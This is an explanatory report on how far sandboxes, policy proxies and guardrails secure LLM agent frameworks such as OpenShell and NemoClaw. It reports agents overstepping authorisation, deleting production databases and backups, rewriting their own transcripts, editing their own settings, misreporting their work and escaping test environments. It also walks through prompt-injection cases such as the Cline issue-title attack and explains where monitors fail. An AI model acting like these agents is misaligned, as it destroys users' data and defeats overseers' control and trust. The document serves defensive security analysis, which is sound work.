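# How far sandboxes and guardrails can be trusted to secure LLM agent frameworks

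## Agent frameworks, their security layers and the meaning of assurance

An agent framework, also called a harness, is software that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop, passes it data and carries out the actions it chooses. A language model by itself only produces text. The framework acts on some of that text by writing files, starting programs and sending requests to other computers. Examples include OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run around the clock, and Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which are made mainly for programming. Organisations that run these programs on valuable systems put protective layers around them, such as isolated execution environments, network filters and approval steps. Together, these layers and their configuration form a security stack. How far anyone can trust such a stack depends on where each layer sits,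 which kind of harm it addresses and what else has to work for that layer to work.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to look into a bug report on a project's public issue tracker, reproduce the fault and post a reply. The framework first assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the developer's request and a list of tools the model may call. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case to fetch the issue. The framework fetches the issue, adds its text to the prompt and runs the model again. The next tool call contains a shell command that runs the project's tests. The framework starts that command as an ordinary process on the machine and adds the output to the prompt. A third tool call posts the reply through the tracker's web service, using an access token. *Externalization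 in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe, and notes that production frameworks also cap the number of steps, the cost and the depth to which agents can start further agents.

The model receives the operator's rules, the developer's request, the stranger's bug report and the test output as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data, so if the bug report contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it. Prompt injection is text in data the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction.

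Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs input from a web form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately, but an LLM has no such separation. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that outsiders can persuade to use its privileges for them. On this view, developers can make prompt injection rarer but may never eliminate it, so they have to limit what a manipulated model can do.

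In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and found that 65 of 116 textbook mechanisms had no counterpart inside the agent. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the framework. A command that the author of a bug report wanted to run therefore has the same rights as a test command that the developer wanted.

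Something close to this example happened in February 2026 to Cline, a coding agent with millions of users. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), citing the grith.ai blog, reports that an attacker placed an instruction in the title of an issue. The AI agent that sorted the project's incoming issues executed it, and the attacker obtained the token for publishing Cline's software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish an altered release, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines for about eight hours. The release was downloaded around 4,000 times. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) attributes the scale of the damage to permissions, because an agent whose only job was to sort issues shared credentials with the release pipeline.

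### Where the layers sit on the path

The sandbox takes effect when the shell command starts. It is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, so the tests can read the project folder but not the developer's private keys. Some sandboxes are containers, which share the host's operating-system kernel. Others are microVMs, which are lightweight virtual machines with their own kernels. An operator can run either the whole framework or only its commands inside the sandbox.

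When a program then tries to reach the web service, the connection passes through a policy proxy, which allows or denies it by rule. A credential broker can sit at the same point. It holds the access token and attaches it to permitted requests, so the token never reaches the model or the shell command. The broker addresses a weakness that Li and colleagues found under Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where one process can read secrets such as API keys from the environment of another process belonging to the same user.

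Guardrails are checks on an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. One might scan the bug report before the model reads it, and another might examine the shell command before it runs. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others are language models. Human approval usually comes just before an action. Zhou and colleagues also describe two looser arrangements, in which a person reviews the results afterwards or the agent stops only when it meets a risk signal such as an irreversible operation.

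Logging lets someone find out what happened and perhaps interrupt an attack in progress, though it does not block any action itself. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may show up in the log. The log's location matters because an agent that can edit its own transcript can remove the evidence. Li and colleagues observed Claude Code and Codex CLI rewriting their transcripts when run in the most permissive mode.

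A product description is clearer when it keeps these layers separate. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) objects to disclosures that report a single "security layer", because a reader cannot tell which of several failures the layer is supposed to prevent.

### Four ways to come to harm

With hostile content, the case described so far, the attacker only needs to be able to write something the agent will read, and needs no account or code on the machine. Levi's *GitLost* reports a demonstration by the security firm Noma in which a crafted issue in a public repository caused GitHub's own agent to disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories.

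A malicious add-on or dependency brings its own code, so it does not have to persuade the model to do anything. Agents install packages, as other software does, and many also load skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that third parties publish. NVIDIA, which makes a sandbox for agents, likens each third-party skill to "an unreviewed binary with filesystem access". The Cline case involved both kinds of harm. Hostile content deceived the sorting agent, and then a tampered package reached people whose own agents had not been deceived. Cline says the package delivered no malicious code, but the attacker could have used the same route to deliver some. A guardrail that scans text for injected instructions does little to stop a malicious installation script.

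An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by pursuing its task through means the user did not want. *Permitted but Unauthorized* gives the example of a service account that can cancel any job in a project when the agent's ticket covers only one pipeline. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this a risk of authorisation rather than capability. In an example from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches a manager's mailbox for material to improve the draft.

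Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authorisation. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 executable tasks and ran each one with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three frameworks. Every task could be completed by permitted means, yet agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning effort barely changed the figure. On matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the instructions or the surroundings led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious injections did (17.6%). The test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so these figures describe how agents behave when no control stops them. A well-configured stack would block some of these actions, but only those that somebody had thought to prohibit. *Explicit authorization scope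 improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the automatic permission checkers in three widely used products wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Neither the user's request nor any tool output had explicitly ruled out 132 of the 143 such actions.

The remaining case is an authorised action that is simply wrong. For example, a developer asks the agent to delete stale test data, the permissions allow it, and the agent picks the wrong table. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a similar loss, in which a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and a 30-hour outage followed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.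 Whether such deletions are plain errors or overstepping depends on exactly what the person asked for, but the agent had the access either way. An access rule cannot separate the right deletion from the wrong one if both need the same permission. Backups that the agent cannot reach would help more, but at PocketOS the agent deleted the backups too.

### Functions and assurance

A security function is a feature meant to provide protection. Assurance is justified confidence that the protection holds. Buyers of security products tend to mistake the list of functions they are given for assurance, as they did before AI.

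*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined the problem for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Shared computers of the time already kept each user's program out of the others' memory, so that a faulty program would not crash the others. Anderson reported that these systems gave limited protection against accidents and that virtually none protected against deliberate attack. The isolation worked as designed but gave no grounds for confidence against an adversary. Anderson explains "certify" as to "be convinced".

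NVIDIA's overview of OpenShell, its open-source sandbox for agents such as OpenClaw, pairs threats with controls, such as data theft with network rules and credential theft with file restrictions. This is a useful list of what OpenShell does. NVIDIA also states that an agent cannot override OpenShell's constraints "even if compromised". That claim is about how the whole system behaves under attack, so a description of features cannot establish it.

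### What a guarantee has to state

Anderson held that a definition of a secure system has to include its intended use, its environment, the threat and what counts as authorised, and that different answers yield different definitions. The same idea gives the form of any honest guarantee about an agent: property P holds against adversary T, in configuration C, if assumptions A hold. For the bug-report task inside OpenShell, it might read:

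- P: no process in the sandbox can connect to any host other than the issue tracker and one package registry.
- T: someone who can write text the agent reads, and who has thereby gained full control over the commands it runs, but who has no other access to the host.
- C: a named version of OpenShell, with its file and process restrictions active from the start, a network policy that lists those two hosts, and no change to that policy during the run.
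- A: the Linux kernel enforces the isolation correctly, every outbound connection passes through the policy proxy, the proxy identifies destinations correctly, and the policy says what the operator meant.

Each part can fail separately. OpenShell lets operators change network rules while the agent runs, and an agent that runs into a restriction can propose an update for a person to approve. Once someone approves an update, C no longer describes the system. P is also narrower than it looks, because a redirected agent could paste a secret into its reply on a public issue, where anyone can read it, without contacting a forbidden host. An operator who wants to protect the secret needs a different P, and probably a different control.

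*Permitted but Unauthorized* found a similar gap in experiments with agents that compete for shared infrastructure. A runtime authorisation layer blocked the actions that exceeded an agent's task but did not prevent all harm, because an agent could still put another at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own work.

A security design can rest on assumptions if its designers state them, because readers then know what remains to be checked. *Kairos* (2026) presents a design for a monitor that can hold back an agent's effects until it has checked them. The paper derives the claim that every event passes through the monitor from the monitor's position on the host, but says that the monitor is tamper-proof and small "by the assumptions".

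### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Those properties of a monitor come from Anderson's report as well. He proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with what the user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

1. It must always be invoked. If any path to a file avoids the check, the check protects only against people who do not use that path. Security engineers now call this property complete mediation.
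2. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise the program under control can alter its own limits.
3. It must be small enough to analyse and test, since people have to be able to satisfy themselves that it is correct.

Li and colleagues applied these requirements to agent defences. Rules written into the prompt ("stay in this directory") fail all three, because the model may ignore them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. A check outside the model can do better, but it must still cover every path, including the shell as well as the file tool, and the agent must not be able to change it. In the most permissive mode, the agents in all three coding tools could write to their own settings files, although the experiment did not test whether the tools then adopted the changes.

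A further problem with using a language model as a guardrail is that the text it judges comes from the agent it is supposed to control. *Tether* (2026) contrasts the second model that many production frameworks use to review commands with monitors inside the sandbox that enforce explicit policies. It builds such a monitor, with a policy engine whose correctness a proof checker can confirm.

Anderson did not think a reference monitor made a system secure. He called it a device for containing programs, and said that other parts of the system had to decide who was authorised to do what. A monitor that perfectly enforces a careless policy will still permit the wrong actions. In the Cline case, the shared credential already gave the attacker who targeted the sorting agent a way to reach the release pipeline.

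A security property's trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for the property to hold. Anderson in effect complained that this base was far too large in the operating systems of 1972, because the whole system ran with unlimited privilege and so all of its 100,000 or more instructions had to be correct. For an agent, the base changes with the property. The network guarantee above relies on the kernel, the sandbox software, the proxy, the policy file and whoever can edit that file. It does not rely on the framework or the model, if both run inside the sandbox, because T already controls what they do. If the property is instead that no comment goes out without the developer's consent, and the framework's own approval prompt enforces it, the base also includes the framework, any extension that can alter the framework, and the developer's attention when the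 prompt appears. If the property is that the agent never obeys instructions hidden in a bug report, the base includes the language model, which is neither small nor open to the kind of analysis Anderson required.

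## What the design documents say: OpenShell, NemoClaw and similar sandboxes

OpenShell is a useful case for evaluating a security stack from its documentation because NVIDIA publishes its architecture, lists its defaults and explains the risk of relaxing most of them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package runs OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox and supplies ready-made policies. OpenShell's design changed a good deal during 2026, so statements about it need a version number. The current line is 0.1.x, and NVIDIA lists 0.1.7 as the latest release.

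### The four parts of OpenShell

When NVIDIA (2026) presented its OpenShell reference architecture in October, it named four components:

- The gateway creates and removes sandboxes, stores their policies and decides which users may do what.
- The supervisor checks outbound requests against the policy and controls the use of credentials.
- The sandbox contains the agent and restricts its files and processes.
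- The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay under a ceiling that the organisation has set.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* puts the trust boundary between the supervisor and the sandbox. "Sandbox" here means both the environment where the agent runs and a small OpenShell process that runs beside the agent, starts it and reports what it tries to do. That process never makes policy decisions because it is on the same side of the boundary as the untrusted agent.

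### One outbound request

Take the last step of the bug-report task, in which the agent posts its reply. Suppose a command inside the sandbox opens a connection to the issue tracker. *Architecture* and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* together give this sequence for version 0.1.x:

1. OpenShell intercepts the attempt with seccomp, a Linux facility that filters system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). It intercepts look-ups of host names in the same way.
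2. The sandbox process works out which program is calling. It reads this from the kernel's process records, since a program can put any name it likes on its own command line. It also compares the program file's cryptographic hash with the one it recorded on first use, and a mismatch leads to a denial.
3. The sandbox process forwards the request to the supervisor over an authenticated channel.
4. The supervisor's policy engine looks for an entry that matches the host, the port and the program. If it finds none, it blocks the connection and shows the request to the operator, who can approve it.
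5. The supervisor looks up the host's address itself and rejects internal addresses that the policy has not declared. Some addresses it always refuses, including the one at which cloud platforms hand out machine credentials.
6. The supervisor decrypts the connection, using a certificate authority that OpenShell created for this sandbox, and reads the web request. If the operator has written rules for this endpoint, the supervisor compares the request's method and path with them.
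7. The agent has only ever held a placeholder for the access token. The supervisor puts the real token in its place, opens the connection to the tracker and relays the request.

Each runtime also removes the agent's other routes to the network, in case the filter that intercepts its traffic fails. Docker and Podman, which run containers, start the agent's container with networking turned off. A virtual machine gets no network device. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, applies a network policy that permits only the supervisor. The Kubernetes protection is weaker, because Kubernetes accepts network policies even on clusters whose network plugin does not enforce them. NVIDIA tells operators to verify enforcement themselves, which suggests that OpenShell's start-up checks may not detect missing enforcement.

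The supervisor can check the host and port without trusting anything on the agent's side, but to identify the program, it relies on a report from the sandbox process, which runs under the same user identity as the agent. OpenShell protects that process in several ways, but the program check still has a larger trusted computing base than the host and port check. An operator who wants to keep data away from a host should therefore leave it off the list, because listing it for one "safe" program gives less assurance.

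In step 7 the supervisor acts as a credential broker, so an agent that searches its environment for secrets finds only placeholders. This prevents theft of the token, but a manipulated agent can still misuse it by sending requests to the tracker, because the supervisor attaches the real token to every request that the policy allows.

### One file access

If the project's tests try to read a key file left in the sandbox image outside the project folder, the kernel that runs the workload, not the supervisor, decides whether to allow it. The kernel applies restrictions that OpenShell set before the agent started.

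One restriction is that the agent runs as an ordinary user without administrator powers, so normal file permissions apply to it. In mid-2026 OpenShell dropped its privileges shortly before it launched the agent. In version 0.1.x the sandbox process rejects any environment that would give it root rights. An operator can still weaken this restriction by choosing a numeric user ID that happens to own files on a mounted disk, because the agent then inherits that owner's access.

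Landlock is a Linux security module that lets a process restrict file access for itself and everything it starts. By default, OpenShell makes the working directory and the temporary folder writable and system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` readable. It allows no access to any other path, so the kernel refuses to open the key file.

A program that cannot open a file might try to get at its contents through other system calls. A second set of seccomp rules therefore blocks calls that mount file systems, load kernel modules or read another process's memory. Operators cannot relax these rules.

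Version 0.1.x also fails closed. The agent does not start until the supervisor has confirmed the boundary. If the supervisor later disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent, and the runtime ends the workload unless the connection recovers in time.

All of these file rules are based on location. The agent may overwrite or delete anything inside its working directory, so Landlock would not stop a mistaken deletion there.

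### Whether the supervisor and the agent share a kernel

In the spring of 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described the proxy that checked the agent as running inside the agent's sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* stated that every runtime, including the virtual machine, ran the supervisor inside the sandbox workload. In mid-2026, NVIDIA still called the supervisor in that position "the local security boundary". Under this design, an agent that gained full control of its container could have attacked the proxy, and the credentials it held, without leaving the container.

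Version 0.1.x moved the supervisor out. NVIDIA now describes it as "completely separate to the sandbox" and lists its location for each runtime. Whether the two still share a kernel follows from that list:

- Under Docker and Podman the supervisor has its own container, so it still shares the host's kernel with the agent.
- Under Kubernetes the supervisor has its own pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes schedules together). The two share a kernel whenever Kubernetes places both pods on the same machine.
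- With the virtual machine runtime the supervisor is a process on the host, and the agent has a kernel of its own inside the machine. They share none.

So the redesign helps on every runtime, mostly against attackers who control the container but have no kernel flaw to exploit. NVIDIA says the sandbox side now holds no service credentials or signing keys. Against an attacker with a working kernel exploit, the Docker arrangement offers little more than before, because whoever controls the kernel controls both containers. On Docker, assumption A of the network guarantee in the previous section ("the Linux kernel enforces the isolation correctly") still refers to the same kernel that the agent's commands call thousands of times a second. With a virtual machine, the attacker also needs a flaw in the software that separates the machine from its host.

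An operator who wants the stronger isolation of a virtual machine probably has to select it. In the version that *Sandbox Compute Drivers* covers, the gateway checked for Kubernetes, then Podman, then Docker, and never chose the virtual machine automatically. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design for companies that first gives each user a virtual machine, with network access denied by default and human approval required for actions that change anything. A second phase adds OpenShell inside that machine. The virtual machine protects the company's other systems from a kernel exploit, but an OpenShell supervisor running as a container inside it would still share a kernel with the agent.

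### Monitoring from separate hardware

BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, in effect a network card with its own processors, and Sentry is NVIDIA's monitoring software for it. Both are optional, since OpenShell's four parts also run on an ordinary laptop. NVIDIA (2026) announced the combination in September, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments and in some cases misreported what they had done. NVIDIA concluded that agents need security controls independent of them.

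*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a reference design in which the card sits on the machine's only path to the language model. A proxy on the card decrypts the agent's traffic and checks it against rules. A second program reads the host's memory to monitor the agent's container or microVM. Policies can require the container and its programs to match approved versions. AI models classify the agent's communications to detect changes in its behaviour, and the card can cut an agent off within milliseconds. NVIDIA calls Sentry "trusted even when host resources can't be trusted".

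For network rules, redundancy of this kind is worth having.

 

An attacker who took over a Docker host's kernel, and the supervisor with it, would still have to get traffic past the network card, a separate computer running its own software. The card does less to protect files, because deleting a file inside the sandbox sends nothing through it. The version checks do not help against prompt injection, since an agent misled by a bug report still runs the approved software. Only the traffic rules and the classifiers can catch that case, and the classifiers are guardrails, although better protected than those that run beside the agent. The figure in milliseconds measures how fast the card acts once it has detected something, not how often it detects attacks.

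### Defaults and what they give up

Two organisations can run the same release of OpenShell and have very different protection. Three defaults mattered most in the mid-2026 documents, and NVIDIA has since largely fixed one of them.

In March 2026 NVIDIA described a "best_effort" mode that used whatever version of Landlock the host's kernel supported. On an old kernel the sandbox failed open, running the agent with weaker file rules or none. Before version 3, for example, Landlock could not stop a process from emptying a file it had no permission to write to. OpenShell 0.1.x requires version 3, which arrived with Linux 6.2, and refuses to start without it. The "best_effort" mode still applies to file rules that the operator adds. If OpenShell cannot apply one of those, it may skip the rule, record a high-severity finding and run the agent.

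The second default has not changed. When OpenShell inspects web requests, it starts in "audit" mode, which logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them.

The third concerns endpoints for which the operator has declared no protocol. According to the mid-2026 edition of NVIDIA's best-practices guide, the proxy checked the host, port and program for such endpoints and then relayed the data unread. The current proxy decrypts and parses web requests to them and confirms that each request is addressed to the host that the policy allowed. It still permits any method and any path, and it relays non-web traffic without inspection. Endpoints that receive real credentials now reject uninspected connections unless the operator explicitly opts in.

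| Setting | Default | What is lost | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own file rules | `best_effort`, above a mandatory baseline | OpenShell may skip a rule it cannot apply, so the agent can reach files the operator meant to hide | `hard_requirement`, which stops the sandbox from starting |
| Rules for inspected web requests | `audit` | A forbidden request reaches the service and leaves only a log entry | `enforce` |
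| Endpoint with no declared protocol | Check of host, port and program only | The operator cannot allow reading and forbid deleting | `protocol: rest`, `graphql` or `websocket`, with specific rules |
| Endpoints approved during a run | Stay open until someone destroys the sandbox | The policy in force grows wider than the one that people reviewed | Recreate the sandbox, and write recurring endpoints into the policy with narrow rules |
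| User namespaces on Kubernetes | Off | One barrier after a container escape, because root in the container is not mapped to an unprivileged user on the host | Turn them on (NVIDIA has not verified them with its GPU plugin) |
| Runtime (spring 2026 documents) | Kubernetes, Podman or Docker, whichever the gateway finds first | A separate kernel for the agent | Select the virtual machine runtime by name |

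Audit mode is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose an operator correctly writes rules that let the agent read issues and post comments on the tracker, but leaves the default audit mode on. The policy file then appears to prohibit deleting repositories. If the agent sends a deletion request, however, OpenShell logs the violation, attaches the access token and forwards the request, so the repository is protected only if the token lacks permission to delete it.

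NVIDIA's reason for this default is that untested rules are likely to break the agent's work, so it lists switching to "enforce" before a trial in audit mode as a common mistake. That is sensible advice for the first week. The danger is that nothing in the sequence forces anyone to switch later, and the owner of an agent that works well in audit mode gets no reminder. An auditor has to check the running policy to see which mode is active.

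### NemoClaw's presets

NemoClaw adds another layer of defaults, which blocks all outbound connections except those in a baseline policy. It also offers presets that open the network for common services. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* states the main risk of each preset, and some of these risks are large.

The preset for PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, allows downloads and blocks publishing. This prevents an agent from releasing a tampered package, as the attacker did in the Cline case, but not from installing one. The preset for npm, the equivalent for JavaScript, is more permissive. It passes traffic through without inspecting methods, paths or contents, to stay compatible with a networking library in Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. While this preset is active, NemoClaw also relaxes the stricter npm rule already in the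 baseline policy.

The Personal tier, one of the choices during installation, is the most permissive. It lets every program in the sandbox connect to public and private addresses on ports 80 and 443, the usual ports for web traffic. The agent can send anything it can see to any reachable service on those ports without an approval prompt. NVIDIA recommends this tier only for trusted personal workloads with trusted prompts and data, a condition that an agent reading strangers' bug reports does not meet. All connections still pass through the proxy, and the file, process and credential controls stay active. Somebody could therefore truthfully say that an agent on this tier runs "inside OpenShell behind a policy proxy", even though the network guarantee from the previous section is false for it.

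The current NemoClaw guide refers to OpenShell 0.0.116, the last release NVIDIA lists before 0.1.0, and describes the older treatment of endpoints without a protocol. NVIDIA says that on Linux, NemoClaw checks that the version of the gateway it finds is within a fixed range. Someone who installs NemoClaw after reading about the separate supervisor should confirm which OpenShell release it uses.

### The limits of Claude's sandbox and two alternatives

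Anthropic documents three limits of its sandbox runtime for Claude. Sandboxed processes share the host's kernel. The proxy allows or denies requests by domain and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If the agent holds powerful credentials for an allowed domain, the operator has to make sure nobody can use that domain to pass data out or trigger further requests.

OpenShell on Docker shares the first limit. It does better on the second because it decrypts traffic by default, but if an endpoint has no declared protocol or its rules are in audit mode, the agent is about as free as it is behind Anthropic's proxy. OpenShell reduces the third problem by giving the agent placeholders instead of credentials. The agent can still send data out through an allowed domain, for example in a reply on a public issue.

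OpenAI's Codex CLI has its own sandbox, which combines approval policies with limits on execution. Vaughan (2026), in *NVIDIA OpenShell and Codex CLI*, considers this enough for many individual developers. For agents that run unattended, he argues, the question becomes what happens if the agent itself is compromised, and he describes OpenShell, which can wrap Codex and other coding agents, as NVIDIA's answer. According to notes by dsebastien, Microsoft's eXecution Container instead translates one policy for files, network and user interface into the sandboxes that Windows, Linux and macOS already have. Users don't need a new runtime, but the policy then depends on three different mechanisms, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other two. OpenShell has a milder version of this problem, since its four runtimes share a supervisor and policy engine but use different barriers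 behind them.

### From a description to a working control

These documents are good evidence of what NVIDIA intends and assumes. They give an operator most of the configuration and assumptions that an honest guarantee needs, such as Linux 6.2 or later, a network plugin that enforces its policies, and a supervisor that nobody has tampered with. Their claims are also specific enough to be proved wrong, which makes them more useful than a promise of "enterprise-grade security".

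NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* states that container escapes cannot bypass Landlock and seccomp. This is true if the escape only moves a process out of its container, because the restrictions stay attached to the process, but false if it exploits the kernel, because the kernel enforces them. NVIDIA also writes on its *OpenShell* product page that "every action passes through policy enforcement". A diagram of the intended routes cannot establish this, because it depends on the code and every route through it.

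Both the mid-2026 and current editions of the best-practices guide state that the sandbox "cannot bypass the proxy at the network level", although NVIDIA has replaced the mechanism behind that claim. In mid-2026, the sandbox ran in a network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces provided by Linux, with the proxy at the only exit. Version 0.1.x instead uses system-call interception and a different barrier for each runtime. An operator who tested the old mechanism therefore can't be certain that the results apply to the new one.

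NVIDIA's guides also contradict each other in places. According to the OpenShell guide, every network entry must list the programs that may use it, but according to the NemoClaw guide, an operator can omit the list to allow any program. Omitting it could therefore result in either a rejected policy or an open endpoint, and an operator can find out which only by reading the code of a particular release or testing that release.

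## What theory and formal proof can establish

NVIDIA claims that a sandbox "cannot bypass the proxy". This claim covers every possible attempt, so no number of failed attempts can establish it. A mathematical proof can, because it covers all inputs. But a proof applies only to a model of the system and a written property, so its value depends on how well both match what the operator cares about. Theorists have also shown that a monitor cannot exactly enforce some of the properties people most want from an agent's sandbox. Most of that theory is decades older than language models.

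### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its work, so the customer has to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. A company that lets an agent read private files is in much the same position. Lampson also noted that a customer can see when a program does its job badly but generally can't see a leak.

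He sorted the routes by which data can escape into three categories:

- Storage channels are places the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since a dishonest program can encode data in the amounts. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting it to zero is much harder.
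- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can read the message from the resulting slowdowns.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical. He required that the program keep no memory between calls, because otherwise it could collect data during one call and hand it over in a later one. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. For instance, the customer could compute the bill from published rates. Where masking would take too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much information a covert channel carries.

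According to a Purdue University lecture, Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. For agents, the legitimate channel is mostly the harder one to close. A bill sent over such a channel has a fixed form, but an agent's reply is free text, and nobody can compute in advance what it should contain. An agent that can post a comment can leak data in the comment itself, so it has little need for a covert channel.

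### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission there, and the billing records were lost.

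No component broke a rule. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

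Capabilities only partly solve the problem for agents. Fixed code in Hardy's compiler decided which capability to use for each job, whereas an agent's model decides again at each step and can be influenced by untrusted text. Capabilities therefore limit what a confused agent can misuse but do not prevent the confusion, which is close to what David C meant by an "inherently confusable deputy". *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming-language setting. It also related that definition to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted actions.

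### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a violation. Firewalls and reference monitors are mechanisms of this kind, and so is OpenShell's supervisor when it checks requests.

Schneider defined a security policy very broadly, as a condition on the whole set of executions a program can have. A monitor sees only one execution, and only the part that has already happened. Anything it enforces must therefore have a particular form. If Π is the set of the program's executions, the policy holds for Π exactly when some test p(σ) succeeds for each execution σ in Π, taken separately. Two further conditions follow from the monitor's inability to see the future:

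1. If p rejects the beginning of an execution, it must reject every continuation as well, since the program might stop at that point.
2. If p rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning they require that some definite bad thing never happens. For example, "the agent never connects to a host that is not on the list" is a safety property because a forbidden connection happens at an identifiable moment. "The agent eventually gets to reply" is not a safety property, because the agent might still get its turn however long it has waited. It would become one if the policy required that the agent get its turn within an hour.

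A monitor also can't determine whether an agent has followed the policy "No private information flows into public comments". Suppose the agent posts "The fault is in the date parser". Whether this reveals anything about a private repository depends on what the agent would have posted if the repository's contents had been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible executions, but the monitor observes only the one that happened.

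Monitors can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that rules them out. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and rejects any message in the second state, including harmless ones. Schneider showed that several monitors together enforce all of their policies at once, which is useful for layered stacks. But a combination of safety properties is still a safety property, so adding monitors does not avoid this overblocking.

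*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's limit for actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent. The limit does not apply to tools that analyse a program's code before it runs, since these can reason about executions that never take place.

### Proofs that isolation holds

The best-known proof about isolation concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to a few basic functions. It gives programs access to memory and to each other only through capabilities. Its developers proved several properties with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The seL4 project states them roughly as follows:

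- Functional correctness: the kernel's C code does precisely what its specification describes.
- Integrity: a program on top of the kernel cannot change data without authorisation.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn information from other programs without authorisation.

For some configurations, the proofs also cover the compiled machine code and the initial distribution of capabilities. Confidentiality is an information-flow property that no monitor can enforce exactly. The developers could prove it because they analysed the kernel's code, and therefore all its possible executions.

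seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about what remains outside. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of hand-written Arm assembly code are correct, and that the boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper initial state. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well-behaved. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which Lampson would have called covert. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, reported in June that work on verifying a defence against them was still under way.

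Since 2009 nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code, which runs to some 10,000 lines. In the same period developers found defects in unverified configurations, such as those for several processor cores, and small defects in every class of unverified code. So the proofs appear to work as intended, but anyone relying on them needs to know exactly which configuration is running. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the proofs of integrity and confidentiality now extend to 64-bit Arm, and Barry (2026) explains that they cover the virtual processors seL4 gives to guest operating systems. For 64-bit x86 machines, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness.

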